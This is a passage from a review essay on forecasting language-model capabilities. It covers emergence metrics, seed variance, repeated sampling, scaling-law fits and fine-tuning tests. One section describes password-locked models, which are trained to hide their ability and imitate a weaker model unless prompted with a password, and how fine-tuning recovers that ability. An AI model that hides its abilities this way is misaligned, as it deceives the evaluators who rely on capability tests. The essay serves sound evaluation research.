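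Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but that can happen without a model getting any better at identifying correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over options A to D, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. Before the threshold, the real models did no better than 0.75.

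They suspect the same thing happened in the LaMDA analysis. Their guess is that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four plotted tasks, and the smooth curves for smaller models showed no real ability.

The loss on the correct answer has a similar weakness. It can fall because a model has learned what answers to such questions look like, which makes the wrong options more probable too. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together and separated only near the end of training. So the falling loss that Wei and colleagues found on six BIG-Bench tasks is weaker evidence of latent progress than it first appears, at least on tasks with fixed options.

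The threshold result has several limitations. Du and colleagues applied continuous scores only to the two exams, not to GSM8K, so exact match could still explain the flat stretch there. The value 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it does not transfer to other models. They could not check for a similar threshold in other model families, because even the largest Pythia model was at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of its LLaMA models. The scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump.

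Even a bend in the curve, however, is a problem for anyone who wants early warning. The training loss fell steadily, so a developer who knew the threshold could have estimated when the models would reach it. But developers learn where a threshold is only after some model has crossed it, and until then they cannot detect it from either accuracy or the probability of the right option.

### From log-probability to accuracy

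*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the mirage paper by the same researchers and others, found that switching to a continuous score is often not enough to make benchmark scores predictable. It examined each step of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a benchmark score, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question separately, it measured how closely the score tracked training compute. Most of the families included several checkpoints per model, so compute here reflects both scale and training time.

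The calculation starts from the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. Taking the exponential gives the probability $p_{\text{correct}}$. The next step compares it with the other options on the question:

$$q_{\text{correct}}=\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\sum_j p_j},$$

where the sum covers every listed option, right or wrong. The Brier score and accuracy both use these relative probabilities. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the relationship with compute weakened along the way.

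| Score for each question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Probability relative to the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | little changed |
| Accuracy | lower still |

(The first two rows match because these are rank correlations, and taking the exponential does not change the order of the scores.) The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

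Predictability drops most when the metric takes the wrong options into account. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but wrong if all 0.6 is on one of them. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

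The Brier score does not fix this because it is calculated after the correct answer's probability has been divided by the total for all the listed options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 per cent and the three wrong options 1 per cent between them, with the rest on text that is not an option. With more compute, the correct answer rises to 2 per cent and the wrong options to 6 per cent between them, split evenly. The log-probability of the correct answer has improved, but its share among the listed options has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, and the Brier score has worsened from 0.33 to 0.75, which is no better than guessing. The Brier score removes the sharp threshold at the end of the calculation, but it cannot separate changes in the correct answer's probability from changes in the wrong options' probabilities.

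Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was competing with the correct one, so the effects do not simply cancel.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability a model gives each wrong option on each question. This may work, since right and wrong options tended to gain probability together. But at any given probability for the correct answer, the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether such predictions would work.

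The log-probability of the correct answer tracks compute well, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without any gain in ability. Scores that compare the answer options reflect that ability more closely but track compute much less well.

### Different outcomes from the same recipe

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that both sides could accept. If a jump remains after every threshold in the scoring is replaced with a continuous score, it is evidence of a real discontinuity. But most scaling plots have one training run per model size, so a jump between two sizes could also be chance variation between training runs.

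In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much chance affects what a model learns. They trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each model size, the results at many sizes fell into two clusters, one of runs that could add the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly couldn't.

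As the models got larger, the average score and the share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. As a simplified example of how one series of models can then look emergent, suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score rises in even steps from 9 to 81 per cent, but a developer who trains one model at each size could easily get scores of 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90 per cent.

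Zhao and colleagues ran a counting task with 250 seeds. One seed produced a sharp jump across model sizes and another produced an almost straight line, although the data and all other settings were the same.

Addition still required a minimum model size. No model with one layer could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. The cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly, at three layers as depth increased and at two attention heads per layer as width increased. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so someone with a single run per size would have put the threshold too high.

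To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, they replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the clusters remained. This loss is a natural continuous counterpart to exact match, since one wrong token makes the answer to a sum wrong.

Researchers who could not afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, the smaller model scored near zero in most runs. At 10 per cent MMLU, its scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing. With more than 20 per cent MMLU, it scored around or above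 the guessing level in all 80 runs. The larger model did so in every run with 10 per cent MMLU.

The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters at the 10 per cent mixture, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution ($p<0.001$). In some settings, the loss showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. Yet the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across the same kind of runs. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding, based on one run per configuration, that models with equal loss have equal scores. Near a threshold, two models can have almost the same training loss even though only one has the ability.

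The Qwen clusters differed mostly in whether the models could answer in the required format. Those near zero failed to produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, whatever they knew about the subject. Trouble with the format could also explain part of the MMLU threshold, but Du and colleagues argue against this. Their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark with a similar format, so they think MMLU is simply harder.

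A third experiment taught small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, and the test showed which rule each model had learned. Scores for three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 per cent. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but some had learned the wrong one.

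### Jumps between checkpoints

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so their results cannot show whether an ability appears suddenly within a run. Testing that requires many seeds with saved checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) provided them by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

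Individual abilities varied more. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds at five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They used simple prompts with one correct next token. Depending on the prompt, the model had to finish the second copy of a sequence, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence received something. They counted an ability as present once the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

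All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to finish the copied sequence, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Successful runs learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

They then tested whether attention was limiting the ability. They ran the last checkpoint before the jump on the same prompt, but replaced the attention patterns in selected heads with those from the next checkpoint. All other calculations used the older weights. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Replacing the pattern in a single head was less effective because the task needed several patterns together. Copying, for instance, needed two heads much like the pair behind induction.

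This is good evidence that the older checkpoint already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns. The method doesn't provide early warning, because the patterns came from a later checkpoint that already had the ability. The researchers also chose the attention heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer, so some improvement was likely.

The jump may have been more gradual than it looks. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a gradual rise between two checkpoints would look like a jump. More importantly, the plots show probability on a linear scale. If the probability of the correct token rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the curve would look flat, even though the log-probability would have risen by 6.9. The result therefore rules out pass-or-fail scoring as the cause of the jump, but does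 not show that the log-probability was flat beforehand.

The timing also differed between prompts within the same task, so a benchmark that averages over many prompts would show a smoother curve than any single prompt. The prompts still seemed to rely on many of the same components. In the largest models, the heads important for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance.

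Baherwani and colleagues got a cleaner result from an artificial task, where they knew the right attention pattern. The input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits, so the model had to learn 16 sparse parity problems at once. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in sudden steps. When the researchers split the loss by output bit, they found that each step came from the model learning one of the 16 problems. During one of these drops, attention in two heads abruptly concentrated on the relevant bits. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

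In another task, each output depended on a small window of neighbouring cells in an earlier pattern. The loss fell smoothly when the pattern was short, but plateaued before dropping abruptly when it was longer. With 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was the same. Biasing attention shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Because the loss is continuous, scoring thresholds cannot explain any of these drops.

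Grammar gives a less dramatic picture. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed models' preference for grammatical sentences during training with the margin

$$m=\log P(\text{grammatical})-\log P(\text{ungrammatical}).$$

The margin between the correct and incorrect sentences does not improve just because both become more probable, unlike the log-probability of the correct answer alone. For most kinds of grammar, the margin and accuracy rose over the same stretch of training, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The gains were therefore real under a continuous score, but because that score rose with accuracy, it gave little or no advance warning.

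### Which jumps the metric explains

The metric is a good explanation for the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores as models scale up, and probably for many other jumps on tasks where an answer has several parts and earns credit only if all of them are correct. In these cases, testers can detect the hidden progress by giving partial credit or using a larger test. The metric does not explain the threshold on MMLU, where models showed no knowledge of the answers under any of the three scores until their loss was low enough. LaMDA's multiple-choice results are still disputed because the two sides disagree about what a smooth Brier curve means when performance is below the level of guessing.

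Random variation between training runs explains some jumps, a possibility neither side of the original debate had considered. In the addition experiment, the difference between a model that can add longer numbers and one that can't is real and still appears with a continuous score. But the size at which one series of models appears to gain the ability depends partly on the random seeds.

On the parity task, a continuous loss drops suddenly during training, so at least some jumps within a training run are real too. The jump in probability on the Pythia prompts is also real, but it is not yet known whether the log-probability changed first. So far the evidence covers elementary abilities in models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

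The two axes may be connected. Suppose an ability appears at a random point in each training run but tends to appear earlier in larger models. If every run stops after the same number of steps, some models will have gained the ability and others will not. Finished models of the same size would then fall into two clusters, and the successful cluster would grow with scale, as Zhao and colleagues observed. It would also be hard to tell from a small model's failure whether it was unable to learn the ability or only needed more training. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasting such an ability requires predicting both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Estimating that probability directly takes many runs at each size, which is affordable for small models but far too expensive for the largest ones.

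## Forecasting from token probabilities and repeated sampling

If small models all score zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend to a larger model. They instead use measures that start to change earlier, such as the probability a model gives to a correct answer, or its pass rate over a very large number of attempts. A curve with a few adjustable constants can fit almost any past results, so the useful test is how well it predicts a model or checkpoint left out of the fit.

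### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The forecast used only information from before the run, including results from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It assumed that

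$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right]=\alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the average covers a set of problems $P$. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary score does. If a model solves one problem on 10 per cent of attempts and another on 0.1 per cent, its ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 1 per cent.

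OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. It describes the predictions for the other five groups as almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI made this forecast in advance, from smaller models to a larger one, but left out the problems where progress is hardest to see. It used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples, because lower pass rates were too difficult to estimate. It hypothesised that the same law holds for the remaining problems, but did not test this. The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend from smaller models was misleading. Performance had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed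 the pattern.

### Sampling until a success occurs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method called PassUntil for measuring very low pass rates. Instead of making a fixed number of attempts at each problem, the tester keeps sampling until $r$ attempts have succeeded. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated pass rate is

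$$\text{PU}=\frac{r}{K}.$$

If the true pass rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With PassUntil, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average and gives the tester a nonzero estimate to use in a forecast. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and usually gave up after 100,000 attempts.

To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size $N$, that all the tokens improve at the same rate, and that a good enough model would be certain of every token. The pass rate is then

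$$\text{PU}(N)\approx\exp(-cN^{-\alpha}),$$

which has the same form as OpenAI's law. In the example below, $\alpha$ is about 0.3, so each tenfold increase in size halves the logarithm of the pass rate.

| Relative model size | Pass rate | Chance of no success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10 | 1% | 37% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 32% | almost none |

A forecaster who had measured the first two pass rates accurately could predict the other two. Ordinary testing with 100 attempts would probably give a pass rate of zero for the smallest model, which is too little information to fit the curve.

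Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They fitted the scaling law to each benchmark's average and to each problem separately. Fitting problems separately accounts for easy ones that small models already solve nearly every time. For hard problems with too few successes, this method also uses the loss on a reference answer. The benchmarks included HumanEval, questions about dates, and a task of naming films from emoji.

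| Benchmark and model series | Measured pass rate | Error when fitting the average | Error when fitting each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the measured pass rate. The abstract highlights the 0.05 per cent error, but the other results suggest some of that precision was luck. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the compute.

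An estimate from a single success ($r=1$) is very rough. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 90% of such estimates fall between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 30,000. The estimates are also too high on average, by a factor of about nine with $r=1$ and two with $r=2$. Averaging over many problems reduces the scatter but not this bias. Raising $r$ reduces both but requires proportionally more samples.

PassUntil also needs a task where guessing almost never works. On four-option questions, a model can get 25 per cent right by guessing, which would hide a small real gain.

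Even with good measurements, some tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, the pass rate rose faster than the law predicts, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the 100,000-attempt limit.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that the best one determines its performance. Suppose the pass rates in the table come from one mechanism, and a second has a pass rate of only $10^{-16}$ in the smallest model. If the logarithm of the second rate shrinks fourfold with each tenfold increase in model size, the two rates are equal at 100 times the original size. At 1,000 times, the second mechanism gives a pass rate of 56 per cent, compared with the forecast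 of 32 per cent. No practical amount of sampling from the smallest model would have revealed the second mechanism. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the five tasks better, but Hu and colleagues call their test of the explanation superficial, and they did not use it to predict a new model.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Multiple-choice benchmarks need a different approach because guessing scores above zero. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast accuracy in two steps. They first predict the loss on the text of the correct answer from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

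$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E.$$

Then they convert that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b.$$

The remaining letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The curve is flat near chance when the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near the maximum.

They fitted both steps to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the results of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion. Training all the small models took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two targets. The extrapolation was long, since the targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest training run among the small models.

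On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, where it missed by about 17 per cent of the actual score for each model. For the smaller model, using the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on answers cut that error to 1.4 per cent. The same change made the MMLU forecast worse, so a forecaster would have to know in advance which loss to use.

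The success on MMLU also depended on the test format. Bhagia and colleagues had the models rank answers by the probability of their full text, a format in which small models already do better than chance. When models must reply with the letter of an option instead, they do no better than chance until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stopped at 1.3 billion would have produced only flat scores to fit.

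*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a more recent two-step forecast, made before the training run it predicted. The forecast was that a 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained by the paper's more efficient method, would match the estimated score of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a combined score over many benchmarks. The model scored 0.3865 against a target of 0.3852, using about 12 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. However, a combined score is usually easier to forecast than a single ability, because irregular results on different tasks partly cancel.

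### Statistics on expert solutions

Loss on a short answer gives little information about a long chain of reasoning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues give the candidate model a complete worked solution and examine the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens at each point, based only on the preceding text. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to good steps.

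They compute ten measures at each token. These include the loss, the rank of the expert's token among all possible tokens, whether that token is among the model's top few choices, and how uncertain the model is. They average each measure in eight ways that give some tokens more weight than others, for example rare tokens or those where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 statistics, each with the formula

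$$\Phi_j=\frac{\sum_t s_j\,m_{j,t}\,w_{j,t}}{\sum_t w_{j,t}},$$

where $m_{j,t}$ is the measure at token $t$, $w_{j,t}$ is its weight, and $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen so that a higher value means a better model. The final score for a task is the average over its problems.

The weights can distinguish between models with the same average loss. Suppose a solution has three tokens, and the last is the crucial step. Model A gives the expert's tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, while model B gives them 0.70, 0.70 and 0.20. Both have an average loss of 0.77. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 because the last token is rare, the weighted average loss is 1.89 for A and 1.38 for B, so B ranks higher.

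Patel and colleagues first used these statistics to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. Three strong openly available models wrote the "expert" solutions, and the researchers kept solutions that reached wrong answers. They repeatedly used four of the benchmarks to choose a way to combine the statistics, then tested it on the other two.

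| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation with real scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| One chosen statistic | 0.54 |
| Three chosen statistics | 0.78 |
| Weighted combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Each test used new benchmarks, but 60 per cent of the models had also been used to choose the combination. A ranking also has limited value as a warning, because it may show that one model is closer to an ability than another, but not how much more training either needs.

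A separate experiment on one training run comes closer to an early warning. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, then tested them at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. Over ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points with their statistics, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute. Their statistics gave the lowest error on five benchmarks, but on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they were off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exact.

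These curves convert a statistic into accuracy, so a forecaster at step 80,000 would also need to predict the statistic's later value. Patel and colleagues tested that kind of prediction separately on the harder reasoning benchmarks. When they extrapolated to about four times the compute, their average error was 3 per cent of the statistic's range during training. They did not forecast accuracy on those benchmarks, so the evidence for forecasting accuracy comes from a single run and fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

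### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, argue that successful examples give too favourable a picture. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether performance followed a simple curve of the form

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

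Patel and colleagues cite this as evidence that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably, but Lourie and colleagues measured how closely a curve fitted the existing results, not the error on new models. They count a task that follows an S-shaped curve as irregular, although the two-step method might predict it well if the small models were already past the bend. A close fit also does not guarantee a good forecast.

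Their other results show that these trends can be fragile. On one reading-comprehension task, switching the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets seemed better. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three where the trends looked different. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had a different number of options.

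Other tests are more encouraging. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that forecasts for more than half of individual tasks had errors under 10 per cent, though a few were much further off, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reply directly to the claim of unreliability. They predict accuracy $Q$ from compute in a single step:

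$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^\alpha}.$$

For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that chance performance scores zero. In predictions for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, the one-step law had an average relative error of about 2 per cent, against more than 6 per cent for two-step methods. A separate breakdown over twelve benchmarks gives 4.7 per cent for the one-step law. The researchers attribute the two-step methods' larger error to inaccuracies in the predicted loss, which the second step can amplify.

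Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they skipped the intermediate loss. The two comparisons used different curves and extrapolated over very different ranges, to 6.7 times the compute in one and up to 200 times in the other, so they don't settle which method is better in general. More importantly for detecting hidden progress, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will grow after it has appeared, but not when a plateau will end.

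Scaling may sometimes look unreliable because the small models were poorly tuned. In a follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law for the loss with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256, even from models as small as 4 million parameters. They also warn that small errors compound when forecasters extrapolate the loss. Careful tuning might make forecasts of benchmark scores more accurate too, but these experiments were about loss.

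All three critics also helped build a more flexible forecasting method. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 language-model training runs. NeuNeu predicts accuracy for the rest of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20 per cent and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve the true later loss.

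The test covered model families that NeuNeu had not seen in training. Its 80 per cent prediction intervals contained 77.6 per cent of the actual results. Much of its advantage came from the early accuracies. On MMLU, a version without token probabilities had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the full version. Always guessing the average MMLU score from the training runs would have been off by only 3.9 points, so a small average error is weak evidence that a method can predict a jump. These results do not measure how often NeuNeu would predict the end of a plateau or raise a false alarm.

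### Access, multiple solutions and long tasks

Repeated sampling needs only a model's answers and a way to check them. Most of the other methods need the probabilities the model assigns to chosen text, which an outside tester may not be able to get from a commercial model. Patel and colleagues' method needs these probabilities from the model under test, but it needs only the text of the expert's solution, so the expert can be a person or a closed model. Someone must also supply the solutions, which for a dangerous task would mean writing down how to do it.

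Most programming and mathematics problems have many valid solutions. A model may give a low probability to the reference solution because it is more likely to use another method. As Hu and colleagues point out, even a single text can correspond to several token sequences, so the probability of one sequence is not the pass rate.

In practice, one reference solution can still be informative. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. To forecast GSM8K pass rates reliably from compute, they needed a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The relationship between pass rate and the probability of the reference solution was much more stable, and its fitted constants barely changed when they used only models with as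 little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute.

But stable constants did not make the forecasts much more accurate, and on MATH they were stable over a range of only about 100. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues do not know why the probability of one particular solution tracks the pass rate so well when so many other solutions are possible. They also leave open whether the relationship would hold if developers trained models specifically to improve it.

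Both approaches are harder to use on long tasks that involve tools. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, one attempt could use 100 million tokens. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, finding a single success could take a trillion tokens. Having the model read an expert's record of the attack would take far fewer tokens, but at every step its context would contain the expert's earlier actions instead of its own mistakes. It might predict each command well and still be unable to recover after a wrong one. Patel and colleagues have not tested their statistics on such tasks.

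### Changes made after pretraining

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and often apply reinforcement learning, which can change its abilities considerably. *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that this later training did not change GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. But Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to take a model from no successes on a family of programming puzzles to nearly perfect performance.

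Models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently after further training, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates an upper boundary on performance, based on what the best of them achieve. This may be more useful for a safety forecast than the average. But the boundary depends on the post-training methods developers have already tried, and a better method could raise it.

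*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes the more ambitious approach of fitting a joint law to pretraining and reinforcement learning. It tests the law by holding out all runs of one model size at a time. Its four main sizes range from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The paper treats the error on the largest size as the minimum to expect for larger models, including in its own forecasts for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

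Patel and colleagues also followed a version of OLMo-3-7B through post-training. They could extrapolate their statistics to nearly twice the training compute with an average error of about 4 per cent of the statistics' range. The statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with benchmark accuracy, which suggests token probabilities remain informative after pretraining. But because both were measured at the same checkpoints, the correlation does not show that the statistics improved before accuracy did.

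## Fine-tuning as a test for abilities a model does not yet show

Measuring token probabilities and sampling repeatedly leave a model's weights unchanged. A tester who can change the weights can also train the model briefly on a task and see how quickly it improves. This is useful because a model that fails a prompt may lack the ability, may have nearly developed it, or may have it but not use it in response to that prompt.

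In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a translation test.

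In principle, a small amount of training can distinguish the three cases. A handful of examples should bring out an ability the model already has. A nearly formed ability should take more examples, though stronger models should need fewer than weaker ones. If the ability is absent, a small training set should do little. These are differences of degree, so the result depends on how much training the tester uses.

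### Hidden concepts in image generators

Abilities can form during ordinary training before prompts reveal them. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked the models for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data.

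With plain prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried requesting a more intense blue than the picture needed, and adding the internal signal for "blue" directly to the model's activations. Both methods worked in every run from about step 6,000. In the later steps, the model seems mainly to have learned to connect its input to concepts it had already separated. When Park and colleagues put the final model's input-processing module into earlier checkpoints, plain prompts began to work at about the same point as the other two methods.

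Park and colleagues also trained models on photographs of faces. When the concepts were gender and smiling, the model eventually learned to produce the unseen combination. When the concepts were gender and hats, intervening on the model's activations produced images of women wearing hats from around step 500,000, but a plain prompt still did not after 2 million steps.

Neither method worked on the circles before step 6,000, so the methods detected the ability soon after it formed but did not predict that it would form. A tester also has to know which concept to look for, and the clearest results come from very simple pictures.

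### Password-locked models

Naturally hidden abilities are hard to study because testers rarely know what a model could do with a better prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose, by fine-tuning models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They measured the models' true performance with the password and tried to recover that performance without it.

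On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective.

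When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on a weaker model's answers, many of which were wrong, it stayed below its true level of performance however many answers they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. This often worked, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that the locked model almost never found a correct solution to reinforce.

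These models may be easier to unlock than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the hidden ability specifically for the task, and fine-tuning may have hidden it only superficially. To test whether the hiding was superficial, they trained small transformers from scratch with the password already in the data. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

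### The emergence law

Password-locked models have the ability by design. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning could also predict emergent abilities in stronger models while the available models still scored near chance.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and plotted task scores against pretraining loss. When the models were prompted with a few worked examples, scores showed the kind of loss threshold that Du and colleagues had found. Fine-tuning moved that threshold towards weaker models, and more data moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss behaved alike after fine-tuning too.

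Snell and colleagues describe performance with a flat line that bends upwards:

$$\text{Perf}=A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the score before emergence, and $A$ is the slope after it. The bend comes at a loss of $E(D)$, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$ through the emergence law,

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

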